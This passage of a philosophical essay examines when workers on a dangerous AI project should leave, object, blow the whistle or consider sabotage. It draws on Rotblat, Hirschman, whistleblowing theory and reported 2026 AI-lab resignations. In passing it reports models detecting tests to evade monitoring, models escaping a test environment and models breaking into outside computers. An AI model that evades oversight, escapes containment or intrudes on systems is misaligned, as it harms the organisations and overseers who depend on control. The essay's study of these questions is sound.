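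*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that we more easily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect her reputation. A consequentialist therefore has reason to become a person who doesn't decide each time whether to be honest, like Railton's husband, who doesn't calculate whether to visit his wife. But the engineer can't become such a person simply by deciding to on the afternoon the report is due.

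A better reply, based on Yudkowsky's argument, is that the worker's certainty should itself worry her. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 workers on dangerous projects can prevent a disaster only by lying, and that all of these workers know it. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the others is just as certain but mistaken. Among 100,000 workers, 100 are certain and right, and 999 are certain and wrong, so a worker who feels certain has only about a 9% chance of being right.

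A 9% chance of preventing a disaster could still justify a lie, depending on how much harm the mistaken lies do to others. With these numbers, a rule of lying when certain does more harm than good if each mistaken lie causes more than about a tenth of the harm that each justified lie prevents. An exaggerated report might well cause less harm than that. Publishing dangerous plans could easily cause more, since it might bring about the disaster it was meant to prevent. So the reply is strongest against drastic acts that could themselves be catastrophic, and weaker against small deceptions.

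It also applies to people who are sure that nothing will go wrong. The directors' confidence that they can control the technology is no better evidence than the engineer's confidence that they can't, and the directors have more money at stake.

She can best improve on 9% by finding evidence that people who are mistakenly certain would not have, such as a fault that two sceptical colleagues can reproduce. But the better her evidence, the less she needs to exaggerate it, because an accurate report should alarm the regulator. The hard case is a regulator or board of directors that sees good evidence and does nothing.

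## What happened when people left, and when they stayed and objected?

An engineer whose directors ignore an accurate warning can still leave or keep objecting. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book about what people do when an organisation gets worse. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though its customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. It could do without their money because the government covered its losses. Exit can therefore weaken voice, although managers may also listen more carefully to someone who could easily leave. An AI company with eager investors and many applicants may be in a similar position to the railway.

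### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start Britain's bomb project because he feared a German bomb. He left the American laboratory at Los Alamos in December 1944, and explained why in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints part of the essay as *Rotblat Account*.

Rotblat at first objected to the work itself. In a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he called it "abhorrent" to use his knowledge to make an atomic bomb. In August 1939 he asked his former professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein would not tell him what to do, but said that he would not do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat changed his mind. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph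 Rotblat*, he recalls reasoning that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb, so the Allies needed one to make sure that nobody used it.

Rotblat reasoned roughly as a threshold deontologist does. He thought that scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction, but that the danger of a Nazi victory was great enough to override the rule. His justification would therefore last only as long as the danger did.

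Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and soon saw how much money and labour the bomb required. Germany was losing the war and could hardly match that effort. But he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was lodging and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day in the fight against Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr also warned Rotblat about a nuclear arms race between East and West.

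Rotblat's host at that dinner was James Chadwick, the head of the British team. In a 1989 conversation with historian Martin Sherwin, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat says Chadwick told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat says he then decided to leave because his purpose was gone. He does not suggest that he expected his departure to slow the project.

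When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed him a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat was a spy. According to the dossier, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the dates it gave, and the intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless. It contained what Rotblat calls a grain of truth, because he had met somebody in Santa Fe with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The intelligence chief still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

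The Americans tested the bomb less than seven months later, so his leaving can't have delayed it much. In the formula for resigning, his contribution was easy to replace, and the value of his warning was zero because he was not free to give one. His silence also meant that nobody could follow his example, since even a colleague with the same doubts would have thought he was going home because he missed his wife.

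### Why his colleagues stayed

Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists planned to wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He considered these scientists a minority with a social conscience, and thought that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

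The argument about Japan is a serious outcome-based reason for staying, but curiosity is not a moral reason. Waiting until after the test to object was a bad plan even for someone who cared only about results, because Hiroshima was bombed only three weeks later, which left these scientists almost no time to change anything.

Rotblat's account is a little unfair to some of the scientists who stayed, because Chadwick gave him intelligence that most people at Los Alamos did not have. One veteran of the project, quoted in CERN Courier, had also joined out of fear of Hitler. He faced the question of whether to continue in May 1945, when Germany's defeat made clear that Hitler had no bomb. Almost everybody continued, but he and others like him had seven months less than Rotblat to act on the news. Rotblat did not claim to be better than them. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could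 not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### The Chicago scientists who objected

Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, says that many of the project's scientists began to worry about the postwar world as the fear of a German bomb faded. The most outspoken worked at its Chicago branch, where they formed a committee under the physicist James Franck. In June 1945 the committee sent a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, says that Eugene Rabinowitch was mainly responsible for the text and that Leo Szilard was another leading member.

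The Franck Report asked the government not to use the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. It argued mostly from consequences, predicting that a surprise attack would make other countries lose trust in the United States and set off an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Szilard followed it with a petition to President Truman that appealed more directly to the country's moral responsibility.

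Officials did not act on either document, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Staying and objecting was no more effective at preventing the bombings than Rotblat's departure. The objectors were trying to change a nearly final decision, and because of wartime secrecy, they could address only the officials making it.

The scientists who objected achieved more once they could speak in public. After the war, scientists set up groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control. Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from 1945 until he died in 1973. Rotblat considers the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which recommended an international authority for nuclear energy, an important outcome of these scientists' debates. Governments at the United Nations then failed to agree on international control, and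 the arms race began anyway.

Meanwhile Rotblat helped found the Atomic Scientists' Association in Britain. When the British government decided to build its own bomb, the association's vice-presidents, several of whom were close to the establishment, effectively vetoed any antinuclear statement. That made the association useless for influencing policy, and it dissolved in 1959. People who keep their access to power can lose most of their freedom to criticise it, as happened here.

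Rotblat had more success working with Bertrand Russell. In 1955 Russell asked him to chair the press conference for a manifesto on nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed days before his death. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, the first of which brought together 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War. Rotblat later won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Rotblat's resignation doesn't explain all of this. Russell wanted him in the chair because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions. He would still have had that qualification if he had stayed until 1945. Rabinowitch and Szilard stayed, and both attended the first Pugwash conference. Rotblat also didn't use his departure to win people over, since he disliked talking about it and wrote the 1985 essay only after an editor pressed him.

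### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Unlike Rotblat, Jacob Coxon was free to explain why he left. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8, 2026, and called on other staff to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

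In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought the models were becoming harder to monitor, since they can now detect when they are being tested. His warning was a prediction about how a well-meaning company would behave, which is harder to prove than misconduct and easier for the company to dispute.

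Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. This is a good answer to people who think warnings about extinction are a way to advertise the technology's power. Giving up the shares makes him more believable, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. His sacrifice was also limited, because he kept his OpenAI shares and gained an enormous audience. Coxon does well on Williams's test for moral self-indulgence, which is whether a person has given something up, but the result isn't decisive.

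His reasons were partly duty-based. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", which a person can reasonably object to even if the gamble pays off. He also made an outcome-based argument, since he thought the race would make a disaster more likely and wanted his colleagues to act differently.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only ways to nudge them towards better behaviour. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly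 accurate.

Nolan reports that Marks thinks the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. That explains the companies' behaviour more than Marks's own. The natural outcome-based defence of Marks and Hubinger is that both lead safety teams and would be hard to replace with someone equally worried. A duty-based critic could reply that Hubinger is helping a company run a risk that he puts at more than one in ten.

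Their agreement probably mattered a great deal, because Anthropic's supporters could have dismissed a man who had been there for four months more easily than the people in charge of its safety research. Coxon's exit also gave them an occasion to speak. Hirschman at first treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but after studying the collapse of East Germany he accepted that they can reinforce each other, and they seem to have done so here.

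Many more employees had already spoken up that summer without leaving. In July 2026, by Nolan's count, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies signed an open letter after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment. They asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts the number of signers at over 1,100, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

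Their reasoning was outcome-based, and it addresses the problem of quitting alone. Each company fears that its rivals will overtake it if it slows down, so a government that can slow all of them removes the main excuse for racing. Signing also didn't require anyone to give up a job. This helps explain why over a thousand people signed a letter while very few resigned, but it makes a signature weaker evidence of what someone is prepared to do. The co-founders' signatures are especially awkward, since they were asking the government for something they could partly have done themselves. They would presumably answer that slowing one company achieves little if the others carry on.

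### David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On October 3 he announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*. His main demand, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), was that AI companies take the kind of precautions that nuclear plants do.

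Robinson's reason was outcome-based. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Small risks add up here too. If each launch had an independent 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches would be about 22%. That may be acceptable when a failure means a chatbot giving bad advice, but not when it could kill people. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, but this doesn't really answer Robinson's complaint that it strengthens them after things go wrong.

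Robinson's old job also resembles that of a safety researcher who must sign a report before a release. If he thought the launches were too hasty, his reports may have helped make them look respectable, although they also gave the public information it would not otherwise have had.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on November 26, 2026. He left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. This reason is purely outcome-based, and it is nearly the opposite of Joe Carlsmith's judgement when he joined the company.

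Zarkesh mainly argues that good intentions can weaken a company's limits. If staff believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they see keeping it ahead as altruistic and safety commitments that slow it down as harmful. He uses this to explain how Anthropic changed its strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to work on more capable AI at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to think it should push towards AI that improves itself. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

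He accepts that Anthropic has set useful precedents and published valuable safety research. But he thinks it sped up the race, partly because Chinese developers could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. He also thinks its hostility to China and to its competitors made cooperation harder. The hostility is convenient, because Anthropic's staff would find it harder to justify racing against OpenAI if they had a higher opinion of it. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

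Zarkesh says he did not see how motivated his reasoning had been until he left. His testimony is useful and fits Yudkowsky's warning about people who think they must win for everyone's good. But people who leave have biases too. Someone who has given up a job he was proud of has a reason to believe he was right to go, and Zarkesh spent the next three months mostly among people outside the company. He now wants Anthropic's staff to question their beliefs about their rivals so that they can negotiate a slowdown with those rivals.

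Some people gave reasons that had less to do with results. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's deal with the US Department of Defense. She said she did so on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and later wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he wanted his words to come from "a place of integrity and wholeness", which is close to what Bernard Williams meant by integrity.

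### What followed the warnings

Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the day after he published it. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill, and credits the post with achieving what a decade of hearings had not.

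That gives Coxon too much credit, because some of the politicians were already active. Representative Greg Casar had written to Anthropic on August 10 about incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers. In a second letter, dated September 2, he called the company's answers insufficient (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). That month he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI (*Reason*, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Casar would have had good reason to support such a bill even if Coxon had never posted. As of early December it had not become law.

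Public opposition to new data centres had also grown. It became a majority view in polls around February and March 2026, and by September over 70% of Americans opposed having one built near them. Lichtenberg suggests that this opposition gave Coxon an audience that earlier critics lacked. Sharma, who had left the same company seven months earlier with a similar warning, reached roughly a hundredth as many people. Opposition to data centres, the summer's break-ins and the support of Coxon's senior colleagues could each explain part of the difference, but this one comparison can't show how much each contributed.

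Lichtenberg's less flattering explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience is no evidence that he is right or that Sharma's warning was worse.

Some evidence suggests that the companies changed their conduct, but much of it predates Coxon's departure. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training while they investigated the break-ins. Nolan thinks they did so partly because of staff concern, which is a point in favour of staying and objecting. But OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. Anthropic had said before Coxon left that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns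 with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes.

By late November Anthropic had gone further. Zarkesh says it had brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. He is a critic of the company, so his praise is credible. OpenAI had published figures it used to keep secret on how well its models predict text. These figures could help companies agree on a pace. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, though he notes that OpenAI may expect such a measure to favour it. He does not say that the resignations caused any of these changes. The resignations may have helped, but the companies were also facing angry legislators, worried staff and embarrassment over their models' behaviour.

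Coxon does not seem to have started a mass departure. Zarkesh wrote almost three months later that not many people leave Anthropic. It is much harder to tell whether the post put off applicants, because people who decide not to apply rarely announce it.

### What leaving can cost

When a senior safety researcher leaves, the company may lose their team and close colleagues as well as their objections. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. It dissolved another team, which studied whether the world was ready for very capable AI, when Miles Brundage resigned that October. The Next Web describes this as a pattern of disbandments. Futurism reported that Rosie Campbell, a close colleague of Brundage, then resigned too, partly because he had left.

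The people who cared most seem to have left first, as with Hirschman's railway. If a company is likely to close a team when its leader resigns, the formula for resigning should count the whole team's work as part of what she would achieve by staying. But a leader may also resign because the company is neglecting her team, and it may be about to close the team anyway. Leike complained as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded a third team in February 2026 although its leader had stayed and taken a new title. So staying does not always protect a team, and a leader who sees hers losing its resources may do more good by leaving while people will still listen to her.

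### Famous departures are a biased sample

The engineer can't predict her own prospects from these cases, since she knows of them only because they attracted attention. Most people who leave a dangerous project quietly, or whose warning nobody shares, never appear in a newspaper. The successes of people who stay are even harder to see. If a manager cancels a risky release because an employee objected in a meeting, there is no disaster to report, and probably nobody outside the company hears about it. Counting well-known cases therefore tends to overstate the public effect of leaving and to miss some of what people achieve by objecting in private.

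Even among the famous cases, the number of views varied widely. Leike, Sharma and Coxon averaged about 41 million each, but the median was 6.1 million. Leike had led a major research team, and an unknown engineer should expect far fewer views.

A consequentialist still has to count the small chance of a huge response. In the starting example for the formula, the engineer should leave if her warning would cut the risk by more than 4 in 100,000. Suppose that an ordinary warning would cut it by 1 in 100,000 and one received like Coxon's by 100. If *q* is her chance of such a reception, leaving is better when:

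100*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) > 4

This holds when *q* is more than about 3%. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or joint statements about AI safety since 2023, and only Coxon's had an effect on that scale. One in five is far above 3%, but the five exclude everybody whose warning was not notable. If 50 people resigned over safety in that time and one got such a response, the chance was 2%, and staying was slightly better. Nobody knows reliably how many left. View counts are also a poor guide to how much a warning reduces the risk of disaster.

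Coxon's case was unusual because senior colleagues confirmed what he said within a day and recent incidents had given the public a reason to believe him. To improve her odds, she could find out before resigning whether any respected colleagues would publicly support her. If several would, she may not need to resign, because the whole group could publish the same warning and keep their jobs.

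## Is there a duty to warn the public as well as to leave?

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. If the engineer leaves her project just as quietly, she stops adding to the danger, but the people at risk learn nothing more about it. Philosophers disagree about whether she has done enough.

Ethicists mostly discuss the duty to warn the public as a question about whistleblowing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, a whistleblower is usually an insider who goes outside the normal chain of command to reveal non-public information about something illegal or immoral, in order to stop it. An engineer who gives a journalist a suppressed test result fits this definition. Jacob Coxon fits it less well, because his warning was mostly a prediction.

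### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions. He had in mind the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes an early version, which permits an employee to go public about a dangerous product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concerns;
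3. they have not satisfied her, and she has tried every other channel in the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right;
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

Read literally, the first condition excludes the engineer, because her project will probably harm nobody. A 1990 version, summarised in *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, requires only a substantial threat of harm, and a 10% chance of a billion deaths surely meets this condition. Meeting the third condition could take months, while the directors may plan to release the system next week. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a more sensible wording, which requires her to use only as many internal procedures as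 is reasonable given the danger.

She will find the fifth condition hardest to meet. Few warnings get the response Coxon's did, so she has no strong evidence that hers would prevent a disaster. The 1990 version requires only a reasonable chance of success, but most employees lack even that. De George would therefore permit most of the staff to speak out but not require them to. He takes success into account because whistleblowers often suffer badly, and people need not make huge sacrifices for others, especially when the sacrifice would achieve nothing.

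Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, calls this justification a form of consequentialism, but most consequentialists would be more demanding. If the engineer's warning has a 1% chance of lowering the risk of disaster from 10% to 9%, it saves 100,000 lives in expectation. Unless the warning would do serious harm, a consequentialist would say she ought to give it, however much she would suffer for it.

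In another respect, De George's conditions seem too permissive. He requires evidence for a duty to warn the public but not for permission to warn them. An employee who has complained all the way up to the board may therefore publish an alarming claim she can't support. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* is mainly about government secrets, but it rules out disclosing anything without adequate evidence. The engineer should accept the same limit, since a false alarm could put her colleagues out of work and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

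### Davis's complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis thought De George's theory did not fit real whistleblowers. They usually suffer badly for speaking out, they rarely prevent the harm, and some of them report wrongs that don't harm anyone in the ordinary sense. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Boisjoly then told a presidential commission what had happened inside his company. He could no longer save the crew, but he still seems to have had a duty to testify.

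Davis explains this by complicity. In his view, an employee must speak out if she believes, truly and with justification, that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals what she knows. If Boisjoly had kept quiet, his work would have helped the company give a false account of the disaster. Davis does not require that speaking out prevent any harm. He bases the duty on complicity because whistleblowers are generally "deeply involved in the activity they reveal", as he puts it in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*.

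But a component the engineer has built works just as well after she denounces it, so it is not obvious how a failed warning would end her contribution. Davis's theory fits a safety researcher better. Suppose her managers quote her report misleadingly to reassure the public. Correcting them publicly would stop her work from helping to deceive people, even if the release went ahead, whereas resigning quietly would not.

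The engineer's duty to warn depends more on what she has already done. If she had built nothing, she could avoid complicity just by leaving. Once the company has her component, she can't take it back by resigning, and a warning may be the only thing she can still do about it. She is then like the woman who poisoned the teapot and must warn the man who is about to drink from it.

Oddly, Davis thinks that only a current insider can blow the whistle. This may be just a point about what "whistleblowing" means. If it also limits the duty to warn, the engineer could escape that duty by resigning, even though her component would still be in the system.

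### Where the two theories disagree

Suppose that the company is doing wrong, that the employee can prove it, and that she has tried every internal channel. The theories then give these verdicts:

| Her own work | Would a warning probably succeed? | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to the danger | Yes | Duty | Duty |
| Adds to the danger | No | Permission only | Duty |
| Harmless | Yes | Duty | No duty |
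| Harmless | No | Permission only | No duty |

The third row is a problem for Davis. Suppose the cafeteria worker finds a memo on a tray showing that the directors hid a failed test, and a regulator would stop the release if she handed it over. It would be appalling for her to throw the memo away on the grounds that her lunches had nothing to do with the test. Davis could reply that she has an ordinary duty to prevent harm, separate from any duty based on complicity. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study*, people have such a duty, even towards victims of a harm they did not cause, if something fundamental is at stake and they are close enough to know about it. The duty is stronger if they can help and nobody else will.

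In the second row, Davis is more convincing, at least about the lead designer. Someone who built the most dangerous part of a system can't excuse his silence by saying a warning would probably fail. But if a warning would certainly fail and ruin his family, a duty to speak seems too harsh. It would be better to combine the theories, so that the more a person has contributed to the danger, the less likely a warning needs to be to succeed before he is obliged to give it.

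### Promises of confidentiality

Most employees have promised to keep their employer's secrets. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* accepts that breaking this promise can be justified, but says that doing so may leave "moral residue", such as a duty to apologise or make amends.

The promise can't settle what the engineer owes to people outside the company. Suppose a builder promises a hotel owner not to mention that a balcony is unsafe. The owner can release the builder from duties to the owner, but not from the duty to warn guests who are about to step onto the balcony. Similarly, an agreement between the engineer and her directors can't settle whether a billion other people should be warned about a risk to their lives. If she knew about the danger when she signed, as the directors might point out, that makes her look worse for signing but doesn't give them a right to her silence.

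The promise still covers whatever the public does not need to know. The engineer may reveal that the system failed a safety test and that the directors ignored the result, but not the company's designs or customer list. Some professions include this exception in their rules. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* describes guidance that puts public health and safety before a client's confidentiality. A company that hires someone bound by such rules has little reason to object when she follows them.

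A consequentialist would judge such promises by the effects of breaking them. If a company expects leaks, its managers may stop writing down their doubts and keep worried staff away from important work, which would make the project more dangerous. Leaks would do less damage if employees predictably broke their promises only over serious dangers that managers had refused to deal with. This might even help, because the company could avoid embarrassment by fixing the problem. On this view, the engineer should keep the promise when she merely dislikes the company's strategy, because the loss of trust would outweigh the small benefit of disclosure. A deontologist might well agree, but would also care how the company got the promise, and would give little weight to one obtained by threatening the engineer's savings.

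### Loyalty to colleagues

Some business ethicists think that employees owe their firms loyalty and that whistleblowing therefore needs a justification. Others reply that a job is just an exchange of money for labour. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Ewin argues that loyalty is not always a virtue, though disloyalty is always a vice. Even if the engineer owes the company some loyalty, it would be strange if that required her to help hide a danger to the public.

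She has stronger obligations to her colleagues. Several may have told her privately that they share her fears, and if she publishes what they said, they may lose their jobs over a decision they did not make. She should ask them first, or leave them out. A junior colleague who followed a bad instruction can also fairly expect her not to name him. But her colleagues' wish for a higher share price gives her no reason to keep quiet.

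### Warnings that spread dangerous knowledge

A warning can cause harm. If an AI system can help someone design a virus, an engineer who publishes the exact prompts that made it do so shows terrorists how to get the same help. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, writing about state secrets, argues that a leaker never knows enough about the context to foresee the effects. Kumar and Santoro reply that this is true of every choice under uncertainty, so it can't rule out all leaks. They are right, but some information is so dangerous that the engineer should keep it from the public even if she is fairly confident that nobody would misuse it.

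This makes De George's fourth condition harder to meet, because the evidence that would convince an impartial observer may be something she should not publish. She could show it privately to an official or an independent expert, who could then publicly confirm the danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a government coordinator to receive such reports. At the time, the United States had no clear office for them, and passing on nuclear secrets that a model had revealed could have been a crime.

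### How law changes the cost

Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think it should be part of how an institution corrects its own mistakes. Jing objects that this relies on organisations that already work well. Where they don't, a law can partly help by providing an outside channel and punishing retaliation. De George might excuse the engineer's silence if she would lose her career and savings by giving a warning, but she no longer has that excuse if the law protects both and a regulator has to investigate what she reports.

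In 2024 the law gave AI workers little help. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares when he left OpenAI because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such a promise is harder to defend than a promise of confidentiality because it forbids even criticism based on public facts, so it mainly protects the company's reputation.

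That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risks and to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate channel if one exists, a position close to De George's third condition.

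California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly answers them. It protects warnings about catastrophic risks, defined as those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The engineer's project easily passes that threshold. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it protects a safety researcher but perhaps not the engineer. It also covers only reports to managers and public authorities, not to newspapers.

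The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company has broken no law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree so much about AI. The bill reduces this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out contractors who test frontier models.

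In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. They were still only a proposal in late August. A draft called the Great American AI Act would also protect whistleblowers, but it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In October three House members introduced a bill for workers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. It would protect those who disclose wrongdoing, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), so it might not help someone who reports a lawful danger. The engineer should not rely on any of these bills until it becomes law.

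European Union law is closer to De George's conditions. A 2019 directive protects people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since August 2026 it has covered the AI Act. It also protects a worker who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act on her report in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. Her report must concern a breach, but the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee whose company ignores a catastrophic danger could probably identify a breach.

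Even a good law does not help a worker who can't show why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The engineer should put her complaints in writing, with dates, well before she goes public. This record would be useful evidence if the company retaliated, and would show that she had given her managers a chance to fix the problem.

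## Can sabotage or violence be justified?

Suppose the engineer has reported a dangerous fault to her managers, a regulator and the press, and the directors still plan to release the system. She may wonder whether she could stop the release herself by wasting time, damaging equipment or, at the extreme, attacking the people in charge. These acts break different duties, so an argument that excuses one may not excuse the others.

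An employee who deliberately works slowly breaks her contract and deceives the colleagues who rely on her work. The deceit is usually the more serious wrong, because she could refuse the task openly and accept being fired. Someone who damages property violates the owner's rights, usually deceives people as well, and may injure people nearby. On an AI project, secretly corrupting the system is also dangerous because the engineer's colleagues will misunderstand what they are testing, and she could cause the accident she fears. Violence against people breaks the constraint that deontologists take most seriously.

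### The ethics of defensive harm

The best duty-based argument for force starts from self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), only strict pacifists deny that a person may use force, even deadly force, against someone trying to murder her. The entry adds that it is surprisingly difficult to explain why this is permissible and where the permission ends.

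Many philosophers use the idea of liability to explain when violence can be justified. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, Jeff McMahan says a person is liable to be killed if he has acted in such a way that killing him would neither wrong him nor violate his rights. He contrasts this with killing an innocent person to avert a disaster, which may sometimes be justifiable too but still wrongs the victim. So anyone defending an attack on a project's staff has to argue either that the staff are liable or that the stakes are high enough to override the rights of people who are not liable.

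Liability to defensive force is different from deserving punishment. An attacker loses only his right against force that would stop his attack. Hurting a director out of anger, or to make an example of him, is therefore not defence.

Defensive force also has to be necessary, meaning no less harmful method would work, and proportionate to the harm it prevents. Many philosophers add that it must have a reasonable prospect of success. These conditions are hard to apply to the engineer's project because its danger is probable rather than certain, experts dispute it, and a thousand people share the work.

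### Are the staff liable?

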